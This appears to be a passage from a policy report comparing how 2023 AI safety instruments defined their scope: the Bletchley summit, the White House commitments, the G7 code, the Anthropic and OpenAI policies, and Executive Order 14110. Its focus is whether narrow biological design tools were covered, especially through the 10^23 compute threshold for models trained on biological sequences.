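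The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the companies' agreement as a plan for "safety testing at the frontier". The same passage says they agreed to support independent testing of "the next iteration of their models", without specifying what kind of models. Read literally, that would include the next version of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, but the phrase is too loose to be good evidence of such a commitment.

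Britain also announced its AI Safety Institute, a public body for testing and research. Its first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready for the general-purpose models due the following year. Its remit was broader. In its account of the preparatory events, the UK government wrote that the institute would examine "new types of AI" and look at risks to biosecurity. This allowed the institute to test biological design tools but did not require it to, and the developers of such tools had not promised to provide them. According to the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023), the scientific report that the hosts commissioned was to cover the "capabilities and risks of frontier AI".

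Participants put off eight more ambitious ideas until the next summits, in South Korea and France. Most were about stricter rules for powerful models, such as requiring developers to prove that a model is safe before they release it. One was wider in scope. Some participants thought that certain risks depend on where people use a system, and suggested that any AI in critical infrastructure should have an infallible off-switch. That would cover a narrow program that balances the load on an electricity grid. Such a program is narrow AI in the "use cases" sense from the September introduction, which had otherwise disappeared and is unrelated to bioengineering.

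People outside the government had different ideas of what the summit's scope had been. Frank praised the hosts for being precise, but described the scope as the safety of foundation models at the research frontier, with no place for narrow systems. The Gradient Institute told its readers that frontier AI was the summit's primary focus and contrasted it with narrow AI. On the forum LessWrong, however, *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans* gave the full British wording, including the clause about specific narrow AI with potentially dangerous capabilities. That clause was in the scope text, but little that happened at Bletchley suggested it existed.

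The government's written statement to Parliament a week later, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (UK Parliament, 2023), also left out narrow AI with dangerous capabilities. In it, the science department described the Declaration as "an initial, mutual understanding of frontier AI" and listed the testing plan, the scientific report and the new institute. The statement does mention AI for the life sciences under the objective of using AI for good, where the department announced a £100 million fund to apply it to disease.

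## Why did the UK include narrow systems when a leading proposal left them out?

In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues proposed binding rules, and possibly licences, for foundation models only. They excluded narrow models "even when these models could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities", because they thought other laws would suit such models better. Less than three months later, the British government included narrow AI in the summit's scope.

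### The argument for leaving them out

Anderljung and colleagues explained why they left out narrow systems in two sentences and a footnote. Their examples were models that search for more toxic compounds or more virulent pathogens. They argued that anyone who builds such a model intends or at least foresees the harm, so existing laws and regulators should already cover its deliberate creation. Where the law was unclear, they thought governments should amend it urgently. They added that the developer's state of mind would make liability much easier to establish than for a general model.

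The developer of a chatbot, on the other hand, may honestly not know what it can do. Anderljung and colleagues based their case for new rules on three problems with frontier models:

- Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. As developers trained larger language models, the models abruptly got better at tasks as different as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Nobody can test a model on everything it might be able to do.
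- Developers struggle to make a model safe to release. They can train it to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals, and a developer cannot guard against an ability that it has not discovered.
- Models proliferate. The most advanced ones cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so people who could never have built one can misuse a copy.

A regulator that watched only hospitals, power companies and other sensitive users would miss a criminal who found something dangerous in an ordinary chatbot. So Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules that applied to the developer, from the development of a model until after its release. Such rules seem unnecessary for a model built only to make viruses more dangerous, since anyone who finds one knows what it is for and who is responsible.

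Developers need to know before they start training whether a rule will apply to them, and excluding narrow systems also made this easier to determine. Anderljung and colleagues suggested, as one option, exempting every model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, an amount of computing that they estimated would cost roughly $100 million or more. They wanted a clear exemption to avoid burdening small and academic developers, whose models they expected to add very little to the overall risk. A compute threshold would not work for dangerous narrow models, which can need very little computing. MegaSyn, the drug-discovery model that proposed nerve agents, ran on an old desktop computer.

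### Does the argument work?

It works well against someone who sets out to build a tool for finding poisons, but less well against the developers of MegaSyn, the system behind their example about toxic compounds, who built it to find medicines. The scientists behind AlphaFold 2 and RFdiffusion were not trying to hurt anyone either. If a stranger copied one of these tools and used it to design a weapon, only the stranger would have criminal intent.

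Developers of narrow systems and of chatbots differ too little in what they foresee to justify different rules, though Anderljung and colleagues could appeal to the word "foreseen". Specialists did foresee the misuse of drug-discovery models, and von Csefalvay thought that everyone in the field knew it was possible. But Matt Clifford told MPs at a House of Commons hearing a week after the summit that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before its release, partly to find out whether it was dangerous (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). Like an academic protein-design group, OpenAI has made something useful and knows that a few people might abuse it.

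The claim about existing law is also weak, because Anderljung and colleagues did not name a law. The obvious candidate is the Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits states from developing, producing, acquiring or using biological and toxin weapons. The treaty would plausibly cover a government that built a virulence model for a weapons programme. It much less clearly restrains a university that publishes vaccine-design software, even if that software would also help someone design a pathogen.

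A worse problem with liability is that it usually comes after the damage. In their appendix, Anderljung and colleagues explained that they wanted to regulate development only for models that could cause harm too serious to remedy afterward. A deliberately worsened pathogen is a clear example, since suing or imprisoning the developer would not help people already infected. To prevent the harm, a law would have to forbid or restrict the model itself, and Anderljung and colleagues were not sure that such laws existed.

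Of the three problems the proposal describes, only unexpected capabilities clearly separates general models from narrow ones. A protein-design tool won't pick up an unrelated skill such as Farsi, and whoever tests it knows roughly which dangers to look for. This is a good reason to treat narrow tools differently, but it also means that checking them might take fairly little work, which weakens the case for leaving them out altogether.

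General and narrow systems are hard to release safely for the same reason. Anderljung and colleagues observed that whether a model's output is harmful can depend almost entirely on context that its developer never sees. Their example was copywriting, which can help a company write to its staff or help a propagandist. Predicting which mutations let a virus escape immunity is likewise useful to both vaccine developers and attackers. A chatbot's developer may even have the easier job, because users often reveal what they want in plain English, while someone who enters a protein's technical specification into a design program doesn't have to say why they want it.

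Narrow models also proliferate, and two of the five examples that Anderljung and colleagues gave were narrow. One was StyleGAN, a model from the chip company NVIDIA that generates photographs of people who do not exist. NVIDIA released it openly in February 2019, and investigators found fake social media accounts using its pictures later that year. The other was AlphaFold 2. DeepMind announced it in November 2020, and two years later researchers released OpenFold, an open model of similar ability that needed much less training data and ran faster. Anderljung and colleagues cautioned that some of their examples were benign, and OpenFold presumably is. But it shows that a powerful biological model can spread in the way they feared chatbots would, even if nobody steals it.

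The proposal also cited a narrow system, MegaSyn, as evidence that the ability to help a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons was "starting to emerge". It then cited an experiment in which researchers connected a language model to the internet and a remotely controlled laboratory, and found that the model would in some cases plan the synthesis of illegal drugs and chemical weapons. The proposed rules would have covered the language model but not MegaSyn.

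### Two models with the same ability

Anderljung and colleagues made one exception in another footnote. A foundation model would count as frontier AI if someone could fine-tune it until it posed a severe risk in a single narrow domain.

This makes sense for the company that trains the original model, because its customers may turn the model into something the company never imagined. Clifford made a similar point to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He said that users can fine-tune a model on biology data as easily as on cooking data, and that if a developer lets the public fine-tune a model, governments should also test it after fine-tuning.

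But the exception also means that what a model was built from can matter more than what it does. Suppose one group fine-tunes a large language model to design viruses, and another trains a specialised model from scratch on genetic sequences that does the job equally well. The first group's starting model would be frontier AI under the proposal, but the second group's model would be exempt unless a regulator decided that genetic data was broad enough to make it a foundation model too.

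The problem was already partly real in 2023. To illustrate how their rules would work, Anderljung and colleagues described a general-purpose assistant that could help create vaccines but could also predict which versions of a pathogen would escape the immunity vaccines give. They classed it as a severe risk with some safe uses, and suggested that its developer might have to check customers' identities, restrict fine-tuning and monitor use closely. Virologists already used specialised protein models to predict immune escape. These models were surely much weaker than the imagined assistant, but even a very good one could have been exempt from all these safeguards because it was too specialised.

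The exclusion can still be reasonably defended. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their scheme partly assumed that highly capable foundation models would keep needing enormous resources, which would leave a government only a handful of rich companies to supervise. If millions of people could afford to build such models, they thought it might be better to regulate how people use them and to invest in protection. Narrow biological tools were already cheap enough for university groups to build. Licensing their developers could easily have been expensive and prevented very little, so other measures, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, may have made more sense. Anderljung and colleagues instead argued from the developer's intentions, which are a poor guide to how dangerous a tool built for medicine is.

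### The reasons the British gave

The UK government gave its reasons in a single passage of its introduction to the summit. It was selecting systems by the risks they posed, so it had no reason to leave out a dangerous system merely because it was specialised. It also said it was considering narrow systems alongside frontier AI because it could not know "how narrow or general the riskiest AI systems of the future will be", or how much risk would come from general AI using narrow AI as a tool.

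The first reason extends to narrow models a precaution that Anderljung and colleagues had applied only to general ones. They wanted rules to cover models that could be dangerous, not just those already shown to be, because nobody could predict which abilities the next generation would have. British officials were also unsure which kind of model would have those abilities. In a paper on the future of frontier AI, the UK government noted that narrower systems might perform best in some uses, and that combining narrow models was one way people might build more general ones. If that is right, a government that watches only today's general-purpose models could miss dangerous abilities that emerge in narrow ones.

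However, while this uncertainty is a reason to monitor narrow AI in general, it does not explain why officials chose bioengineering as their example or how they would recognise the next dangerous field. Anderljung and colleagues had warned of this difficulty in their own definition of frontier AI. If a rule applies only to dangerous models, somebody has to judge a model's danger before knowing whether the rule applies. Some of them therefore preferred to define the frontier by new and broad capabilities, without reference to danger. The UK did much the same for general-purpose models but kept the danger test for narrow systems.

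The reason about tools is stronger, and the July proposal supports it. Anderljung and colleagues compared an AI model to a carpenter, who can do more with better tools. They noted that a language model with a calculator and a search engine performs much better than one without, and that better tools can make the combination more capable even if the model hardly changes. They expected companies to start designing tools especially for AI models. Somebody could therefore make a chatbot more dangerous just by publishing a better protein-design program. If a government had tested the chatbot a month earlier, its results would be out of date, and the July proposal would not have required anyone to tell the government about the new program.

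Still, the difference probably has more to do with what each scope was for. Anderljung and colleagues were designing rules that could lead to fines or the loss of a licence, and every extra category would have brought in more developers, including academic ones. The UK was setting the agenda for a two-day summit, so it could easily add a category without having to say who would inspect a university's software or on what authority.

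Their definition of the frontier also left a gap, because unlike the July definition it did not mention danger. The UK government said it had built on definitions already used by companies and civil society groups, and its wording is very close to that of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported that the Forum defined frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones and can perform a wide variety of tasks, which also leaves out danger. A government that borrowed such a definition but wanted to choose systems by risk needed another way to include dangerous models that were not general. The category of narrow AI with dangerous capabilities provided one, though that may not be why officials created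 it.

### What officials said about it

The published text is the only known evidence of the motive. Jonathan Black, the other organiser of the summit, is not known to have explained the drafting publicly. Clifford and Emran Mian, the senior official responsible for digital technologies at the science department, answered more than a hundred questions from the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November, but nobody asked them why narrow systems were in scope and neither man raised it.

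Clifford said that the meaning of frontier AI had been "a contentious issue" before the process began. The clause on narrow AI may have been a compromise, perhaps with people who worried about biology, but he did not say so, and the argument could just as well have been about open models or bias.

His other answers make the clause harder to explain. He told the MPs that they should think of AI, other than frontier general-purpose AI, as changing the scale of a problem and not its kind. For example, people could already fake a photograph of an MP with ordinary software, and AI only made it easier. Medicines have to be safe whether a person or a machine designed them. Regulators might therefore need more staff and new skills, but not new powers. "The one exception is general purpose AI," he said, and he thought the new AI Safety Institute could make a unique contribution there.

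This is nearly the position that Anderljung and colleagues had taken in July, with existing law for narrow systems and something new for general ones. It leaves out the second exception that Clifford's own summit had named. He also praised the government for telling companies that were not building extremely capable general-purpose models to get on with their work, since they were "not doing something unusually dangerous". Taken literally, that would include a company selling a powerful virus-design tool. The MPs had asked him about elections and small businesses, so he may not have been thinking of biology. But if officials had added narrow systems because they were firmly convinced that these needed special attention, the summit's organiser would probably have mentioned them.

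### Critics who wanted a wider scope

Most public criticism of the scope in 2023 came from people who thought it covered too little, but they were generally not asking for more attention to protein models.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, objected before the government had published the definition. Davies and Birtwistle (2023) divided the harms of AI into four groups in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, an article on the institute's website dated 7 September. Systems can fail by accident, people can misuse them, companies can exploit workers or personal data while making them, and widespread use can concentrate power or damage democratic institutions. They thought all four belonged under "AI safety", just as safety in aviation and medicine is broad enough to earn public trust.

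They also thought "frontier" was a poor target for regulation, because it keeps moving and there was no agreed way to tell which models had reached it. In their view, risk depends closely on where people use a system and does not simply grow with its technical ability. A system far behind the frontier can do unexpected harm in a new setting, especially if nobody has tested it there or consulted the people it affects.

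Two and a half weeks later the government added narrow AI to the scope, but not in the way the institute's researchers had asked. They wanted the summit to consider cars that crash and software that discriminates between job applicants. The government included only a few specialised systems with dangerous capabilities, and it still selected them by what they could do rather than by where people used them.

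The criticism continued within hours of the new text's publication, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The critics included Allan Nixon of the think tank Onward, a former special adviser to the prime minister, and Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle University. Jack Stilgoe of University College London suggested electoral misinformation, deepfake abuse, labour rights, privacy and the rights of creators as other priorities. The magazine wrote that the event would focus "only" on frontier AI, although it quoted the government's phrase about "very specific narrow systems" further down. Alina Patelli, a computer scientist at Aston University, however, told the Science Media Centre, a British service that supplies journalists with expert comment, that the scope was appropriate and reflected a cautious approach.

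Some critics suspected that the companies had chosen the term to suit themselves. In July, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute had complained that "frontier model" was a moving target that exempted existing models from regulation. This was a fair criticism of Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, because they did not think any model yet released was dangerous enough to qualify. It was less fair to the British definition, which covered models that matched the most advanced ones of the day and so included GPT-4. According to CSIS, many civil society groups nevertheless believed that powerful companies had taken over the idea of AI safety. It didn't help that most of the groups in London that week had not been invited to Bletchley and met at the British Library.

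The government's prepared answer was that other bodies were already dealing with those harms, and it pointed in particular to its own white paper on regulating AI. Edwards replied that the white paper "makes no regulatory changes".

MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee pressed the same point in November. Greg Clark, the chair, noted that the government's standard for disclosing how public bodies use algorithms was voluntary and had produced only six reports in over a year. Mian confirmed there were no plans for an AI bill. He could not say whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to deal with deepfakes in an election, and said the response to the white paper would address that question. The government had a sensible reason for holding a short meeting on a few subjects, but its claim in September that others were dealing with the rest was weaker than it sounded.

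Clifford and Mian were more convincing on other criticisms. Clifford said that bias was a safety risk, and described a summit demonstration in which a model gave less ambitious advice to a person who seemed to be working class. Mian said that civil society groups had attended and that reporters had "massively oversold" the split between present and future dangers. On the charge that the companies had captured the process, Clifford replied that the testing fell on a few very large corporations and not on small firms. That is a good answer to the fear that big developers were writing rules to burden their smaller rivals. But Clifford also assumed that only expensive models are worth testing, and a protein-design tool that a university can build and give away is worth testing too.

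## How did other AI safety instruments of 2023 treat specialised systems?

Most of the other AI safety documents that governments and companies produced in 2023 mentioned biological weapons, but as something that a large general model might help with. Each document's scope determined which developers had to test for the risks it listed. A company could therefore have to test its chatbot for help with pathogens while the makers of a virus-design tool were not required to do any testing.

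The AI safety instruments of 2023 used four criteria to define which models they covered: the range of tasks a model can do, its capability compared with the best existing models, the setting in which people use it, and its danger in a particular field such as biology. Several instruments combined two of these.

### Breadth and rank

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published in May, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) described how developers could test whether a model was able to cause a disaster, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. They considered only "general-purpose models" because they thought a developer could unintentionally train one to be skilled at deception, hacking or weapons design. Markus Anderljung, who had worked on that paper, gave much the same reason with colleagues in July.

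Shevlane and colleagues also proposed a rule of thumb that a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming it was misused or badly aligned. The rule does not depend on the model's breadth. They noted that the user, other people or other AI systems could sometimes supply a missing capability. A tool that only designs viruses might therefore count as highly dangerous, because a trained virologist could supply the rest. But they did not apply the rule to such tools, and the early tests they described were all of language models. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, the company behind AlphaFold 2, so they presumably knew what specialised models could do.

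Shevlane and colleagues loosely define a frontier model as one that is close to or above the average capabilities of the most capable existing models, and that differs from other models in its scale, design or mix of abilities. A large model trained on genomes would easily meet the second condition. Whether it met the first would depend on how the average was calculated, which they admitted would involve many judgement calls. If the average included programming and law exams, a genome model would do very badly.

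The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body whose wording the British definition resembles, used a stricter definition. Google's *Frontier Model Forum* requires a model to be "large-scale", "exceed" the best existing models and handle a "wide variety of tasks". The founders used this definition as a membership rule, so an academic group with only a protein-design tool could not have joined. The word "exceed" was awkward even for the founders, because GPT-4 was itself the most advanced existing model, or close to it. The British avoided this problem by writing "match or exceed".

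On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, the G7, a group of seven large democracies that includes Britain, published a voluntary code for developers. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023) covers systems based on how advanced they are, without requiring them to be general-purpose. It applies to "the most advanced AI systems", including the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems. RFdiffusion, which generates new proteins, is a generative system in the plain sense of the word and was among the most advanced of its kind. The G7 also expected that universities might adopt the code.

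The drafters probably did not intend the code to cover protein-design tools, though one could argue from this that it does. The leaders' statement of the same day, G7 (2023), describes advanced AI as "in particular, foundation models and generative AI". Many of the actions in the code, such as watermarking AI-generated content, suit the developer of a chatbot or image generator much better than a biology department. The code's passage on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks is about AI lowering the barriers to weapons, "including for non-state actors". That wording could cover a design tool, but it emphasises how many people could obtain a weapon rather than how much more dangerous an expert could make one.

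### An image generator at the frontier

In July, several AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, which included testing new models for biological and cyber risks before release. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limits any commitment that refers to particular models to generative ones "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". CNAS (2023), a Washington security think tank, noted that this exempted any model only as capable as GPT-4. It thought that narrower systems were probably exempt too, and that regulating them would also be important.

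The examples in the scope clause make the exemption for narrow systems less certain. The White House commitments covered a new model if it was more powerful than language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 or, "in the case of image generation, DALL-E 2". A new image generator could therefore qualify even if it could not write text. Morris and colleagues classed DALL-E 2 as narrow, and British officials classed its successor the same way, so the commitments covered at least one kind of specialised model.

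OpenAI acted on this reading. In an update for the Bletchley summit, it reported testing DALL-E 3 "within the scope of our voluntary commitments". The testers checked whether the model could provide visual information that would help someone develop, acquire or disperse CBRN weapons.

The commitments do not clearly cover biological models. Their list of models is only a list of examples, so the text does not rule out a separate frontier for protein models like the one for image generators. A company that released a better protein model than any yet available would then have to run the same tests. But "overall more powerful" is an odd way to describe a better protein model, and the White House gave no biological example. The commitments also applied only to the companies that made them, which left out the universities where much of the work on such models happened.

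### High-risk uses

In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for an American AI law. They led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. They proposed that an independent body should license any company that builds advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models that people use in "high-risk situations", for which their example was facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to test its models before deployment, manage their risks and report harmful incidents.

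The senators included specialised AI, since facial recognition is a very narrow system, but they did so because of where people use it. They did not define "high-risk situations". Elsewhere in the framework, they asked companies to tell people when AI makes decisions about them, particularly adverse ones, and to give them a right to human review, which suggests that the senators were thinking of credit, jobs and policing.

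A protein-design tool fits badly into a scheme that judges AI by the setting in which it is used. It runs on a researcher's computer, nearly all its users have harmless purposes, and it makes no decisions about people. A regulator who looked only at the setting would see a university laboratory and miss what the model can do. Shevlane and colleagues raised this objection to the draft EU AI Act in May, writing that models with sufficiently dangerous capabilities could pose risks "even in seemingly low-risk domains". They thought governments needed to assess both the setting and the model.

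The senators also wanted export controls and other restrictions on the transfer of "advanced A.I. models" to China, Russia and other adversaries, and they did not limit these to general-purpose models. A powerful genome model could have needed an export licence under their framework even if its developer needed no licence to build it.

European negotiators ended up with a similar pair of categories. The draft AI Act listed high-risk uses, and the political agreement of December 2023 added duties for general-purpose models, with heavier duties for the most capable ones. A specialised biological model could easily fall outside both categories, since it is not general-purpose in the usual sense and protein design was not a listed use.

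In October, President Xi Jinping announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), which applies to AI in general and does not distinguish specialised systems from general-purpose ones. The ministry called for testing "based on AI risk levels" and for "tiered and category-based management", but it named no tiers or categories. It also urged countries to prevent terrorists from misusing AI. The initiative therefore covers a protein-design tool as much as a chatbot, but it gives developers of either very few concrete steps to take.

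The ministry also wanted AI technologies to be publicly available "under open-source terms", but open release was what worried British officials about biological design tools. The United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023), which accompanied the initiative, lists the Biological Weapons Convention among its related agenda items, a small sign that Chinese diplomats saw a connection with biology. The initiative does not mention biological weapons.

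### Danger in a particular field

The first company safety policies were the closest to the British test for narrow systems, because both companies graded models by how much harm they could help someone do. Anthropic (2023) put its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September, six days before the British government added narrow AI to the summit. It based its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials:

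- ASL-1 is for models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's examples were a language model from 2018 and "an AI system trained only to play chess".
- ASL-2 is for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are not yet useful enough to add much risk. Anthropic put Claude 2 here.
- ASL-3 is for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that show early signs of being able to replicate themselves. Anthropic began with tests for bioweapons risks.

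A model does not have to be general to reach Anthropic's ASL-3. It can qualify by "enabling new methods of attack", which is close to what Sandbrink feared from design tools. But Anthropic wrote that its commitments "primarily relate to" future, more powerful versions of Claude. The only narrow system in its summary of the levels is a chess program, given as an example of a harmless system.

The policy deals with specialised tools indirectly. A model counts as ASL-3 if it could reach the threshold with additions, including fine-tuning and tool use, that cost less than 1% as much as its training. If Claude could help design a pathogen once connected to a protein-design program, that ability would count towards Claude's classification, but nobody would have to assess the program itself.

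Anthropic was less clear about whether such programs belong in the baseline against which it measures Claude. Its summary compares ASL-3 models with "a non-LLM baseline of risk". Many design tools are not LLMs, so they could be part of that baseline, and as they became more dangerous, Claude would appear to add less risk. However, a footnote excludes "other advanced AI systems", and the main text gives search engines and textbooks as examples of what the baseline includes. The footnote probably rules out design tools, but the loose wording suggests that the drafters were thinking about chatbots.

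OpenAI (2023) adopted its Preparedness Framework on 18 December. It rates models from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and autonomy. A higher rating in any one category is enough to trigger restrictions, because abilities in different fields may not improve at the same speed. OpenAI would therefore hold back a model dangerous only in biology. It also promised to test versions it had fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, to find the most dangerous specialised model that someone could make from a general one.

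Two of the CBRN criteria match Sandbrink's distinction between worse harm and wider access. A model is rated high if it "enables an expert to develop a novel threat vector", or if it helps enough that anyone with basic training in a relevant field could create a CBRN threat. OpenAI would not deploy a model that was still rated high after safeguards. A specialised virus-design model might meet the first criterion sooner than a chatbot would. But OpenAI introduced the framework in response to "increasingly powerful models", by which it meant its own frontier systems, and a university that released a dangerous design tool had no such policy to follow.

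### Three systems compared

Three examples illustrate the effect of these choices: a language model about as capable as GPT-4, a small protein-design tool that its developers publish openly, and a large model that learns from the genomes of many organisms in roughly the way an LLM learns from text. The table assumes that each developer has accepted the voluntary instruments and, for the two company policies, that the company built the model itself. It uses "general-purpose" in its usual sense, although some biologists apply the term to protein models.

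| Instrument | GPT-4-class language model | Small open protein-design tool | Large genome model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, May | Covered: "general-purpose models" | Not covered: same words | Not covered: same words |
| White House commitments, July | Not covered: must be "more powerful" than GPT-4 | Unclear: "overall more powerful", but DALL-E 2 is an example | Unclear: same words |
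| Frontier Model Forum, July | Unclear: "exceed" | Not covered: "large-scale" and "wide variety of tasks" | Not covered: "wide variety of tasks" |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September | Covered: "e.g., GPT-4" | Unclear: "high-risk situations" | Unclear: same words |
| Anthropic, September | Covered: "versions of Claude" | Unclear: "primarily relate to" Claude | Unclear: same words |
| G7 code, October | Covered: "most advanced foundation models" | Unclear: "generative AI systems" | Unclear: may be a "foundation model" |
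| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, October | Covered: AI in general | Covered: AI in general | Covered: AI in general |
| US Executive Order 14110, October | Probably not covered: below the general compute threshold | Not covered: too little compute | Covered above a lower threshold for biological models |
| EU AI Act, political agreement, December | Covered: general-purpose model | Not covered: neither general-purpose nor a listed use | Unclear: depends on how broad "general-purpose" is |
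| OpenAI, December | Covered: "increasingly powerful models" | Unclear: same words | Unclear: same words |

Only the Chinese initiative clearly covers the small protein-design tool, and it sets no specific duties for the tool's developers. Several entries marked "unclear" are generous, since they depend on readings that the drafters probably never considered. The instruments come slightly closer to covering the genome model, because it is large and people might call it a foundation model. The British scope would have included both biological models, whatever their size, if they had dangerous capabilities.

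Rules that cover only models exceeding the frontier can also miss a language model that matches the best one available, even though it may be just as dangerous.

### How unusual the British wording was

Several of these documents mention specialised systems. The White House named DALL-E 2, Blumenthal and Hawley named facial recognition, Anthropic named a chess program, and the European list of high-risk uses covers much narrow AI. But none of these four singled out a specialised biological model as a danger. Apart from the British documents, only the American executive order put such models in scope as a category of their own. President Biden signed it on 30 October, five weeks after the British had published their wording. Anderljung and colleagues had described dangerous narrow models in July, but only to exclude them from scope.

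In July, the White House had put biological risks at the top of its list for testers. A few days before the British, Anthropic had also raised concerns about biology and judged models by the harm they could do. The British wording differed in applying that test of harm to a specialised system, whoever had built it and however it compared with GPT-4.

Britain included narrow AI in the scope of its AI Safety Summit, but the code of conduct for developers that it agreed with the other G7 countries does not mention it. The American executive order required companies to report to the government, so it had to specify which biological models it covered. It set the threshold at more than 10^23 operations of training compute for models trained primarily on biological sequence data.

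## How did the US compute threshold for biological models work?

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) dealt with AI in hiring, housing, health care and much else. The biological threshold comes from section 4.2, a short passage on reporting. In it, President Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring certain AI companies to send the government information on an ongoing basis. A company that qualified had to report on:

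- its current and planned training of models, and how it protected that work against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone with a copy run it), and how it protected them;
- the results of its red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for harmful behaviour, and what it had done in response.

The company did not need permission to train or release anything. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that he did not even order companies to run red-team tests or secure their weights. But a company that had to report on both would look irresponsible if it had done neither.

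Commerce was to decide which models qualified and to update the conditions regularly. Biden set two thresholds to apply until Commerce decided: 10^26 operations of training compute for any model, and 10^23 for a model trained "using primarily biological sequence data". Such data records the order of the units in DNA, RNA or proteins as a string of letters.

The biological threshold of 10^23 operations was a thousand times lower than the general threshold of 10^26. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million in rented computing, on rather optimistic assumptions and without counting staff. At the same rate, 10^23 operations would cost about $70,000, which a well-funded university laboratory could afford. Biden also told Commerce to collect reports on computing clusters with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed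 would reach the biological threshold in about 17 minutes and the general one in about eleven and a half days.

The White House did not explain in the order why it had chosen 10^23.

### Did a biological model have to be a "dual-use foundation model"?

Section 4.2 placed the reporting duty on companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models". The definition of that term, in section 3, suits a chatbot much better than a protein model. It has five parts:

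- The developer trained the model on broad data.
- The model generally learned by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of its data from other parts, without labels added by people.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

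Many biological models would be too small to qualify. The biggest version of ESM2, a protein language model from Meta and one of the largest of its generation, has 15 billion parameters, which is hard to describe as "tens of billions". A few models are large enough, such as ESM3, a later protein model with 98 billion parameters from EvolutionaryScale, a company founded by former Meta researchers. Protein language models also usually meet the self-supervision condition.

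Whether ESM3 counts as broad is harder to settle. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts ESM3 and the genome model Evo 2 in the same "general-purpose" category as frontier LLMs. But Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, was cataloguing biological models, and a lawyer for the developer could fairly reply that ESM3 works only with proteins.

So it matters whether a biological model above 10^23 also had to meet the definition, and the text allows either reading. Biden told Commerce to require compliance for "any model" above the thresholds, which suggests that crossing one was enough. If models also had to meet the definition, the biological threshold would have covered almost nothing. On the other hand, the thresholds were a temporary substitute for "technical conditions" that Commerce was supposed to write for a duty about dual-use foundation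 models, so it would be natural to apply them only to models in that category.

Commerce's view seems to have been closer to the filter reading. When its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024), it wrote that the requirements were meant for dual-use foundation models "that meet technical conditions issued by the Department". Taken literally, that means a model had to meet both the definition and the technical conditions. The first reading still seems to fit what Biden signed better, because a special threshold for biological models would have little purpose if nearly all of them were exempt.

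Universities could also argue that they had to report their supercomputers but not their protein models, because the duty to report models applied to "companies", whereas the duty to report clusters applied to "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities". BIS later proposed to define "company" broadly enough to include academic institutions and research centres.

The definition's biological example, helping "non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use weapons, also fits chatbots better than design tools. Until the government's standards institute wrote guidance on red-team tests, companies were to report any tests they had run on whether a model lowered the barrier to biological weapons for "non-state actors". Sandbrink's main worry about design tools was that they would let experts cause worse harm. A protein-model developer could have reported completely and truthfully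 on non-state actors without mentioning that possibility.

### What else did the order ask for on biology?

Biden devoted section 4.4 of his executive order to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". He gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to produce such weapons. The department had to report to him on which types of model posed a risk and recommend how the government might oversee their "training, deployment, publication, or use". Overseeing publication is important because developers give away most biological models.

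He also told the Department of Defense to commission a National Academies study of how AI could increase biosecurity risks, "including risks from generative AI models trained on biological data", and how it could reduce them. The National Academies were also to consider whether training AI on the government's own datasets, especially those on pathogens, could be dangerous. Their 2025 report on AI in the life sciences appears to be the result. Another part of section 4.4 set up a framework for synthesis screening.

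The White House therefore set a numerical threshold for biological models on the same day that it commissioned research into which ones were dangerous, so the figure of 10^23 was not based on any of these studies. This order was reasonable for a temporary reporting rule, which is partly a way to gather evidence.

### Which models were above the line?

A developer can estimate training compute in advance with a short formula:

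training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

In a protein language model, a token is usually one amino acid. For each token in training, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. If the model trains on the same data twice, the tokens count twice.

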